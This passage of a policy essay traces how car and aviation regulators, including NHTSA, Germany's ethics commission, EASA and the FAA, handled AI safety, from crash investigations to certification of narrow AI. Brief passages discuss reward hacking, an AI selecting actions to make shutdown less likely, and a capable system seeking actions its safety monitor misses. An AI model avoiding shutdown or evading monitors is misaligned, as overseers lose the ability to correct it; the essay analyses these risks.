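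The phrase "reward hacking" probably reached *TR 5469* from AI safety research, perhaps at second or third hand, and it arrived without the argument that had made it alarming. *TR 5469* treats it as a property of certain learning algorithms, to be managed like sensor noise or drift. In the 2016 IEEE chapter, the same behaviour was one of the reasons for setting up a board that could review a project before its system became too capable to correct.

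## From 2016: vehicle regulators turn from moral dilemmas to evidence of safe driving

While the IEEE's committees were drafting their chapter on superintelligence, vehicle regulators faced the question of whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. The question comes from the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated since 1967. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In June 2016 the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues reported in *Science* that most people they surveyed approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather not buy one. Some of these researchers helped build Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million choices from visitors about whom an imaginary car should kill.

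This debate was about what a machine should value, though it didn't require anyone to believe that a machine might escape human control. Its outcome gives some idea of how a car regulator handles such questions.

### Ethics as item 11

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for American vehicles and can order recalls. In September 2016 it issued the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which gives guidance for vehicles whose software, rather than the driver, watches the road. The policy lists 15 areas for manufacturers to address. Most, such as crash protection and data recording, were familiar to carmakers. Item 11 was "ethical considerations", which NHTSA's fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* explains as how vehicles handle "conflict dilemmas on the road".

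NHTSA noted that drivers can usually stay safe, get where they are going and obey the law, but that these aims sometimes conflict. If a double-parked van blocks the lane, for example, a car can move on only by crossing a double yellow line, which is illegal and may be dangerous. In harder cases, protecting the people in one car puts those in another at risk. NHTSA pointed out that programmers may create an ethical rule without intending to, because their decision rules or machine learning procedures still determine who bears the risk. It asked manufacturers to make such choices "consciously and intentionally" and to consult regulators, passengers and other road users, but did not say what the choices should be.

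The point about unintended rules resembles what Amodei and colleagues wrote about side effects, but the resemblance alone does not show that the two groups were in contact.

A year later NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, whose 12 elements no longer include ethics, privacy, or registration and certification. In an endnote, NHTSA calls ethics and privacy "important elements for entities to deliberate".

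Officials said the subject was not ready. *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017), from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, attributes the removal of ethics and privacy to confusion about what NHTSA expected. It quotes an agency official who said that "more research needs to be done". The Future of Privacy Forum's *First Take* quotes NHTSA's website, where the agency said that the removed topics "remain important" but that the guidance now concentrates on matters closer to implementation. Williams (2017), an NHTSA manager, wrote on a slide in *Overview of New Voluntary Guidance* that the new version "deletes premature and burdensome items". *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the change because nobody agreed on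 the right ethical framework.

Politics probably contributed too. A new administration had taken office in January 2017, and the official notice, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* (2017), describes a "nonregulatory approach". But a general wish to regulate less doesn't explain why NHTSA dropped these three items and kept cybersecurity. The Federal Trade Commission already regulated privacy, and the states handled registration, but ethics had no other regulator. NHTSA seems to have dropped it because neither the agency nor the manufacturers could say what a satisfactory answer would look like.

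### The German rules

Germany tried to answer the moral dilemmas in 2016, when its transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), contains 20 rules. They put human life before property and animals. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident.

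The commission also forbade trading off one victim against another, although it thought programming a car to reduce the overall number of injuries could be justified. It concluded that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them. The ban on trading off victims follows German constitutional law quite closely. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not trade the passengers' lives for those of people on the ground.

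The ministry then announced that it would implement the rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *German Regulators Craft Guidelines Addressing the Ethical Issues Raised by Driverless Cars*. Some of the rules became binding in July 2021, when a law on autonomous driving took effect. The law requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

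A prohibition like this is easier to enforce than a duty to choose well. An engineer can comply with much of it by keeping estimates of age or sex out of the braking and steering software, and an inspector can check that. German law leaves the harder question of what the car should do when every option kills someone about as open as the 2016 American policy did.

### Hazards in a car that works

By then engineers were working on a more common problem, which was that a car's systems can kill someone even when they work as designed. Low sun can dazzle a camera, for example, or software can mistake a white lorry for the sky. The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, does not cover these cases because it deals with failures of electrical and electronic parts.

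ISO 21448 covers these cases. The International Organization for Standardization released a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022, under the title "Safety of the intended functionality". A developer who follows it works roughly like this:

1. Specify what the system should do and in what conditions.
2. List the dangerous things it could do while working as designed, such as braking too late.
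3. Look for the weaknesses that could cause them, and for the "triggering conditions", such as fog or an unusual vehicle, that would expose those weaknesses.
4. Change the design, or restrict where the car may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Test the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching after release.

The search for unknown scenarios is the hard part. Driving a long way is the obvious method, but it takes too long. Suppose that a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars have no fatal crash at all, the distance needed is

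−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. They estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the required distance. A major software change partway through would also cast doubt on the evidence from the miles already driven.

Regulators and engineers therefore turned to the safety case, an assurance case of the kind AMLAS sets out for machine learning components. The nuclear and offshore oil industries had used safety cases for decades, so the idea did not come from AI safety research. In 2020 UL, an American standards and testing organisation, published UL 4600, which applies the method to self-driving vehicles.

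A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets at night". The developer divides it into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and attaches test results to each. The developer must also state any assumptions, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. After release, the developer tracks indicators that would show that a claim is false. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance, and its scope explicitly excludes the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour.

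In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* invited comments on possible rules for how automated systems sense, perceive, plan and control, and on options ranging from compulsory disclosure to new vehicle standards. A fatal crash had already shown how such rules might have helped.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed what happened.

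The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not properly predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was coming, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The test driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

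The table applies four ways of framing road safety to these facts.

| Frame | What a regulator can ask | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemma | Whom should the car protect? | Nobody had to choose; braking earlier would have harmed no one |
| Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Which part failed? | None, as far as the perception error goes |
| Hazard without malfunction (ISO 21448) | In what conditions does working software become dangerous? | A person with a bicycle, away from a crossing |
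| Safety case (UL 4600) | How did the developer look for such conditions, and what did it assume? | It assumed that pedestrians use crossings, and its risk assessment was inadequate |

The moral dilemma assumes that a car can identify who is in front of it, but Uber's software could not determine whether Herzberg was a person. A regulator with only item 11 of the 2016 policy would have had little to ask about her death, but the regulator could not have used UL 4600 to decide how many false alarms were worth accepting to avoid missing one pedestrian. Uber's one-second delay was a decision about who bears risk. That is clear without moral philosophy, but the delay was still the kind of unexamined rule that NHTSA had warned about in 2016.

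### After the crashes

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. In November 2019 the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. It also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

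NHTSA then turned to collecting facts, and in June 2021 it issued a standing general order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced driver-assistance systems. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes, but in 2025 NHTSA extended this to five days and dropped some minor crashes from the requirement. The order doesn't set a standard for safe driving, but it helps NHTSA notice patterns of crashes early, and a company that conceals a reportable crash clearly violates it.

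In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then stopped. Because its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response to a crash. Emil Vlad had described this kind of accident, caused by a safety response, to the IEEE for aircraft.

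California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV found the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

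Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paused freeway rides after its cars drove into freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026. The defect notice it filed in June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the car might detect the zone but still rank the dangers wrongly, which is closer to a badly specified objective than to a failure of perception. According to KWQC's *Waymo is recalling thousands of robotaxis. Here’s why* (2026), all of the nearly 4,000 recalled vehicles had the fault.

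Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year, and the incursions continued. In early November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the incidents followed earlier "restrictions and corrective actions".

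Accounts differ on whether Waymo's latest fix had failed by then. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November. According to a recall notice summarised by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after a software update of 6 November. Either way, the June remedy had not been enough. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed lanes and the other police hand signals.

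Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not asked about the values built into the cars. In 2016, NHTSA had already included work zones and police directing traffic in a list of things an automated car should be able to handle.

### The rules in 2026

The same approach has spread internationally. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, writes rules that many countries outside North America use to approve cars. In 2020 it adopted a regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its working party on automated vehicles has since drafted a much broader regulation on automated driving, which was scheduled to go before the full forum in June 2026. Under the draft, authorities would audit how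 a manufacturer manages safety, examine its safety case, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and receive reports once the vehicle is in service.

The working party has also discussed AI itself. Much of that discussion has been about definitions and whether a system that keeps learning after approval is still the system the authority approved. The second question is a real regulatory problem, but a car that learns on the road is very different from a general system that evades its operators.

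The United States relies more on enforcement after the fact. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases. In April the new administration announced a framework to ensure the safety of vehicles already on the road, reduce regulatory barriers and promote commercial deployment. At the time, driverless services were limited to selected cities in four states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), and no federal standard prescribed how well an automated system must drive.

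This framework does not cover general AI. None of the 15 areas NHTSA listed in 2016 or the 12 elements it listed in 2017 concerns it, and neither do the published reasons for the action against Cruise and Waymo. NHTSA's 2016 policy includes "control loss" in a list of situations that precede crashes, but there the term means a skidding car. The German commission came a little closer with a rule that allows self-learning systems only if they make driving safer and meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 cover machine learning as a way to build components, and ISO/PAS 8800 has since added more detailed guidance on that.

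General AI is most likely to reach car regulators through language models. In October 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. If such a model drove cars on public roads, the existing rules would cover its driving but would do much less to address what else it had learned to do.

### One model in thousands of cars

There is a good case for the narrow frame. The law tells NHTSA to protect people from unreasonable risks that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and laboratories that train general models are outside its remit. Some 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, and an official's work on superintelligence that year would probably have prevented none of those deaths. Inspectors can check the answers to questions about detection and braking. Better detection and braking also make moral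 dilemmas rarer, since a car that detects a pedestrian five seconds earlier seldom has to choose whom to hit.

The main objection is that crash statistics treat cars as if they failed one at a time, as human drivers mostly do. Thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so they can share a mistake as easily as they share useful experience. In 2016 NHTSA saw only the advantage, that an automated car can "benefit from the data and experience drawn from thousands of other vehicles".

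If each car in a fleet of N = 4,000 has a probability p = 1/4,000 of failing dangerously on a given day, the expected number of failures is Np, or one a day. If the cars fail independently, the variance is also about one, and the police and ambulance services can cope with a car or two. If they all fail together or not at all, the variance is roughly N²p, or 4,000. On average, about 11 years pass without a failure before all 4,000 cars fail on the same day. Until that day, a regulator who looks only at failures per mile cannot tell the two fleets apart.

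Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Waymo's freeway fault was in every car but appeared only when a car met a closed lane. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came closer to the bad case. It put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions because they all asked the company's remote staff for confirmation at once, though any one of those requests would have been harmless on an ordinary day.

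The narrow frame holds despite the objection, because recalls already treat a shared fault as shared, and a company can send a correction to every car within days. But a recall depends on a few early cases to reveal the fault, and a bad update, a cyberattack or a citywide event may come without any. Regulators could ask companies to send updates to a small part of the fleet first, or to provide evidence of how the whole fleet behaves when thousands of cars need help at once. Both would fit easily into a safety case, and neither requires a view about superintelligence. Waymo followed the same logic in November. California's order applied only within the state, but Potter reports that the company also took its driverless cars off the freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

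## From 2018: aviation authorities limit the question to narrow AI

Warnings about advanced AI came closer to the rules for aircraft than to the rules for cars, and they did so through the EU. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from universities, companies and campaign groups, to write ethics guidelines. Less than two years later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, built its first AI plan around the group's requirements. The group's first draft had included a warning about self-improving machines, but EASA adopted the requirements without the warning. The documents show fairly well how that happened.

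### Two versions of the guidelines

The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December and asked for comments. It had received more than 500 by 1 February, according to the European Commission's consultation page, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). One part of the draft listed "critical concerns". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) summarised them as identifying people without consent, AI systems that hide what they are, mass scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons, along with the longer-term possibilities of artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "unsupervised recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence".

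That last phrase closely resembles the distinctive Asilomar wording on systems that "recursively self-improve". The group's members included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE's ethics initiative. Together, the wording and the membership are good evidence that the idea came from people who worried about advanced AI.

Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* summarises the final guidelines of April 2019, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. The group kept the longer-term concerns but moved them from the main chapters to a list of examples near the end. It put general AI and artificial consciousness in a footnote, with the remark that many people consider them unrealistic. The group still recommended regular assessments of the subject, because the possible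 impact was high and the uncertainty large, but did not say who should carry them out.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described the negotiations in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that April. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their proposals covered autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Industry representatives wanted the term "red lines" removed, and the published texts use "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger complained that the guidelines leave out long-term risks and that the group had only four ethicists, but he still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

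"Ignore" is slightly unfair, since the text calls for regular assessments, and this account comes from one disappointed participant. But the two published versions do differ as Metzinger described, and the proposal about uncontrollable AI seems to have lost most of its force before December, when the group first showed its work to the public.

### EASA adopts the seven requirements

EASA had set up a task force on AI in October 2018, two months before the draft appeared, so the guidelines cannot explain why the agency took an interest. They do explain much of the framework it chose. In its first AI roadmap, EASA (2020) reproduced the seven requirements:

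- accountability
- technical robustness and safety
- human oversight
- privacy and data governance
- non-discrimination and fairness
- transparency
- societal and environmental well-being

EASA noted that the guidelines were not binding and promised to help test and improve them from an aviation perspective. In policy transfer terms, this was voluntary emulation. The ideas reached EASA through a text, which it cited openly.

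None of the seven requirements mentions general AI. The group had put its longer-term concerns in a separate part of the guidelines, so an agency could adopt every requirement without coming across those concerns. That separation is enough to explain why EASA left out the warning, even if EASA never considered and rejected it.

EASA then turned the requirements into objectives for companies in "concept papers", which describe what it expects to ask for once it has binding rules. The first came out in December 2021 and the second (Issue 02) in March 2024. In the second edition of its roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it attaches to one design when the general rules do not fit.

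Issue 02 contains an "ethics-based assessment" and an annex that adapts a long checklist from the expert group to aviation. Of the document's 283 pages, EASA gave about seven to the assessment and 38 to learning assurance, its method for showing that a trained model is fit for use. The longest part of the annex covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists what the assessment covers: emotional attachment to the system, personal data, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, gaps in competence, and the risk that staff lose skills they no longer practise.

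De-skilling matters in aviation because pilots may have to fly by hand after years of watching an autopilot. The concept of unfair bias is harder to apply to a device that detects other aircraft. In its checklist, the expert group also asked whether developers had provided a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation. This is close to the IEEE committee's idea of corrigibility, but asking whether a button exists assumes that the machine will stop when someone presses it.

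EASA also surveyed 231 aviation professionals about ethics. They read eight scenarios describing possible uses of AI and rated how comfortable they would be with each, how far they would trust it and whether they would accept it. The average was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. That second result sounds more hostile than it is. If each scenario put off only 13 per cent of people, and the rejections were independent, the share rejecting at least one would be

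1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 67 per cent.

The respondents worried about data protection, accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance, and they wanted strong oversight by regulators. Those are sensible worries about workplace equipment. The survey's scenarios were about jobs in aviation, so it gives little idea of what the respondents think about AI systems that escape human control.

### Approving software that nobody wrote

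To get aircraft software approved, engineers normally write requirements for the system, divide these into smaller requirements, and show which one each piece of code serves. This tracing lets an inspector check why any line of code is there. For the most critical software, the engineers must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

A neural network doesn't allow this, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted until the outputs match the examples. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. Developers also work by trial and error, while aviation standards call for finishing and documenting each phase before starting the next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls this mismatch a recurring obstacle and cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient for every level of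 criticality.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. The developer has to show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model also works on examples it has not seen. As a substitute for tracing outputs to rules, EASA pairs this with the operational design domain, a concept car engineers also use. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, explains that an inspector can no longer trace a given output to a given rule but can establish that it occurred within the conditions the developer declared.

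How much evidence EASA wants depends on how much harm a failure could cause and how much authority the AI has. The table applies EASA's levels of authority to a camera that looks for other aircraft.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Logs nearby traffic for later study |
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Marks another aircraft on the pilot's display |
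| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests a turn |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal, subject to override | Makes the turn when told to keep clear of traffic |
| 2B | Shares a goal and a view of the situation with the person | Divides the watch with the pilot and revises the plan |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a remote person steps in when alerted | Avoids traffic on an aircraft with no pilot aboard |
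| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Does the same with nobody supervising |

### A camera that looks for aircraft

Visual traffic detection is one of the uses on Waller's slides. Small aircraft often fly without transmitting their position, and their pilots avoid each other by looking out of the window. A camera and a neural network could help them spot other aircraft. A company might seek approval for such a system at Level 1A.

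The developer starts with the job. According to an FAA advisory circular, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide and manoeuvre. Two light aircraft that approach head-on at 100 knots each close at about 103 metres a second. The network must therefore find the other aircraft at a distance of at least

103 × 12.5 ≈ 1,290 metres.

At that distance, wings ten metres across fill less than half a degree of the view, so the camera needs fine resolution.

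The developer next declares the operational design domain, which might allow only daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a certain range of sun angles. EASA wants evidence that the data leave no gaps in this domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method, which is to divide the domain into small boxes and check each one. Six variables, such as distance, bearing and sun angle, each split into ten intervals, give a million boxes. At thirty images per box, that makes 30 million images, and a seventh variable would raise the total to 300 million.

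From here the work follows a W. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming back up the right. EASA adds another V for learning:

1. Collect and label the images, and divide them into separate sets for training, for adjusting the design, and for the final test.
2. Train the network and check that it performs about as well on unseen images as on the training set.
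3. Convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. This usually means storing the weights less precisely, which can change some answers.
4. Test the converted network on the real hardware, then check the finished system against the original requirements.

Conversion matters because the network that passed the laboratory tests is not quite the one that flies.

RAND's formula for test miles also shows how much testing can establish here. To be 95 per cent confident that the network misses at most one aircraft in 1,000, the developer needs about −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. A ten-second video of one approaching aircraft may contain 300 images, but it counts as one encounter. The developer could feasibly run 3,000 encounters with hired aircraft, but would need three billion to show the network meets the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic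 failures. So the company should keep the pilot looking out of the window, and claim only that the camera catches some of the traffic the pilot would miss.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical description of the declared domain that can also run as a monitor in service and detect when the system is about to leave that domain. If haze thickens, for example, the display could show the pilot that the camera is no longer reliable.

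The weak point is the choice of variables. The million boxes cover sun angle and distance because someone thought of them. If nobody thought of insects on the lens, the network can still fail on a summer evening inside the declared domain, even when the data looks complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them. It proposes a tabular language for writing them, which should at least make omissions easier to spot.

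Much of this resembles the discussion of distributional shift in *Concrete Problems*, and EASA lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among its aims. But aviation engineers had long looked for unintended functions, and aircraft have always had approved limits for speed, weight and weather. EASA doesn't cite the paper or use its distinctive wording here, so this part of the method looks like the engineers' own.

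### General AI and the limits of certification

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft covers more techniques than Issue 02 and adds Level 3. EASA limits the paper to artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. General AI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", as quoted in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

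The limit to narrow AI follows from the approval method. A developer must declare the conditions in which the system will work and then show that the data cover them. Nobody could write that declaration for a system that can take on any task, let alone gather examples for each set of conditions.

EASA's position is in one respect stricter than the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023, because it offers no route to approval at all. It also names general AI, which car regulators never did. EASA's stated reason is that nobody can supply the evidence needed for approval, not that such a system might evade its operators. The limit applies only to whether an airline may install general AI. EASA has little power over whether a laboratory builds it, or over what such a system might do to aviation from outside the aircraft.

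Large language models can write poetry, translate and plan, so they are much less narrow than a traffic detector, but EASA includes them. It leaves what *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls "a cautious door" open to off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation. Whether a system counts as narrow seems to depend on its declared job and not on the model. An airline might use a language model only to sort maintenance reports, and EASA could judge how well it sorts them. The model would still have its other abilities, which tests of sorting would not measure. This hardly matters for maintenance reports, because a mechanic can read the original. It would matter more if the same model could send instructions to other systems.

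Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning for the first time. Such systems usually learn in simulation, so EASA extends its idea of representative data to representative scenarios. Such scenarios are necessary, but they do not prevent reward hacking, which can happen under perfectly realistic conditions.

From about 2008 the FAA funded a collision-avoidance system called ACAS X. Its designers assigned numerical penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversed instructions, and had a computer work out the advice with the lowest expected penalty, rather than writing the rules by hand. When the results looked wrong in simulation, they adjusted the penalties and ran the calculation again. This closely resembles correcting a badly specified reward, and the work started years before *Concrete Problems*. The finished product was a table that engineers could inspect before anyone flew with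 it, an advantage many learning systems lack.

Level 3 allows operation with the human user remote or absent. If the user is remote, EASA proposes remote oversight, in which a person intervenes after an alert. If the user is absent, it proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. Engineers have put simple, trusted monitors around complicated controllers since the 1990s, so this idea also has an established history outside AI safety research.

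It depends on an assumption, though. Suppose that a controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous action gets past the monitor once in

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours.

If the controller's dangerous actions are the ones the monitor misses, the figure is 10,000 hours, the same as without the monitor. With ordinary equipment, engineers can make the two failures nearly independent by using different sensors and separate design teams. A system of the kind Bostrom described would look for actions that the monitor misses, so the failures would not be independent. The estimate that assumes independence is reasonable for narrow AI, and by excluding general AI, EASA also avoids systems for which it could be wrong.

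The paper would also let a developer claim a "net safety benefit". If the AI clearly makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, but never for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. A camera that detects other aircraft would be a good candidate. Regulators have usually considered what happens when a device fails, without giving it credit for the accidents it prevents.

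### From concept paper to proposed rule

EASA has begun to turn its non-binding concept papers into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, partly because Article 108 of the EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of the Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for the work, names Issue 02 as the basis, so the proposal builds on an earlier concept paper than the latest one. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

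In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it had deliberately chosen to limit, at first, how critical an AI system's function may be, and not to let safety-related systems keep learning in service. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wanted tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not grant AI "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical settings. This would rule out most of Level 2. The association also considers black-box systems unsuitable for such work, and warned that an AI system might invent an answer at the edge of its domain without telling the crew. EASA's monitoring is supposed to deal with invented answers. The dispute over authority will be harder to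 settle, because the pilots' position is partly about safety and partly about who should have the job.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had still not responded to them on 10 September, when it was holding a conference on AI in Cologne, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Another proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

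### The FAA avoids describing AI as a person

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is much shorter than EASA's papers and has no equivalent of the ethics-based assessment. One of its guiding principles is that engineers should treat AI as a tool and describe what it does without personifying it, because personification can blur the responsibility of its designers and operators.

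EASA uses quite different language. Its 2020 roadmap defined AI as technology that "appears to emulate the performance of a human", and its Level 2 covers "human-AI teaming", in which a person and a machine share a goal. An FAA engineer would presumably want to know what function the machine performs and what happens when it stops working.

An engineer who follows the FAA's principle cannot write that an AI "wants" to avoid being switched off, but can still state the warning more carefully. Omohundro's argument depends only on the system selecting actions by how well they serve an objective. In the FAA's terms, shutdown lowers the expected score, so the system selects actions that make shutdown less likely. Still, the principle probably makes officials less likely to think of the warning, since they learn to look for a responsible person behind every failure.

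The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which its developers freeze after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA wants to proceed step by step, and learned AI is the easier case because it avoids the problem of systems changing after approval, which the UN's vehicle working party discussed. EASA set the same limit, but neither agency needed the other, or any AI safety researcher, to suggest it, because regulators were approving fixed designs long before machine learning.

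This limit addresses part of the warning, because a frozen model cannot improve itself in flight. It does less about Bostrom's concern, because freezing a system that learned a bad objective in training preserves that objective. A language model's behaviour also changes with every document it receives, even though its weights stay fixed. A regulator could therefore confirm that a model is the approved version and still not know how it will respond to a new weather report.

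In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), a case study of commercial aviation, Jack Corrigan, Owen Daniels and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that the FAA can largely govern AI with its existing legal powers, at least in the near term. They also found gaps that need further rules or legislation. The law requires the FAA to set minimum standards for the design, construction and performance of aircraft. It does not specify any technology, so it also covers neural networks. But the power to set a standard is of little use until someone has worked out how to test against it, and existing software methods assume code that engineers can trace.

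Another kind of gap involves the pilot's tablet. Many of its apps are not part of the aircraft's certified design, and the FAA oversees them mainly through the airline. A chatbot that an airline adds to the tablet raises different legal questions from one that a manufacturer builds into the instrument panel, although the pilot may rely on both in the same way.

CSET's conclusion about AI in aviation is persuasive, but it does not extend to general AI, because a laboratory that trains a model is not designing an aircraft. The FAA's roadmap omits the warning, but the agency had no obvious occasion to address it. The omission is better explained by the limits of the agency's remit than by a judgement that the danger is small.

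Two crashes help explain why aviation officials might be content with that limit. In October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and 346 people died. The software was simple, conventional and written entirely by people. An agency that had just missed a fault like that had good reasons to focus on narrow systems.

### A common standard and a meeting place

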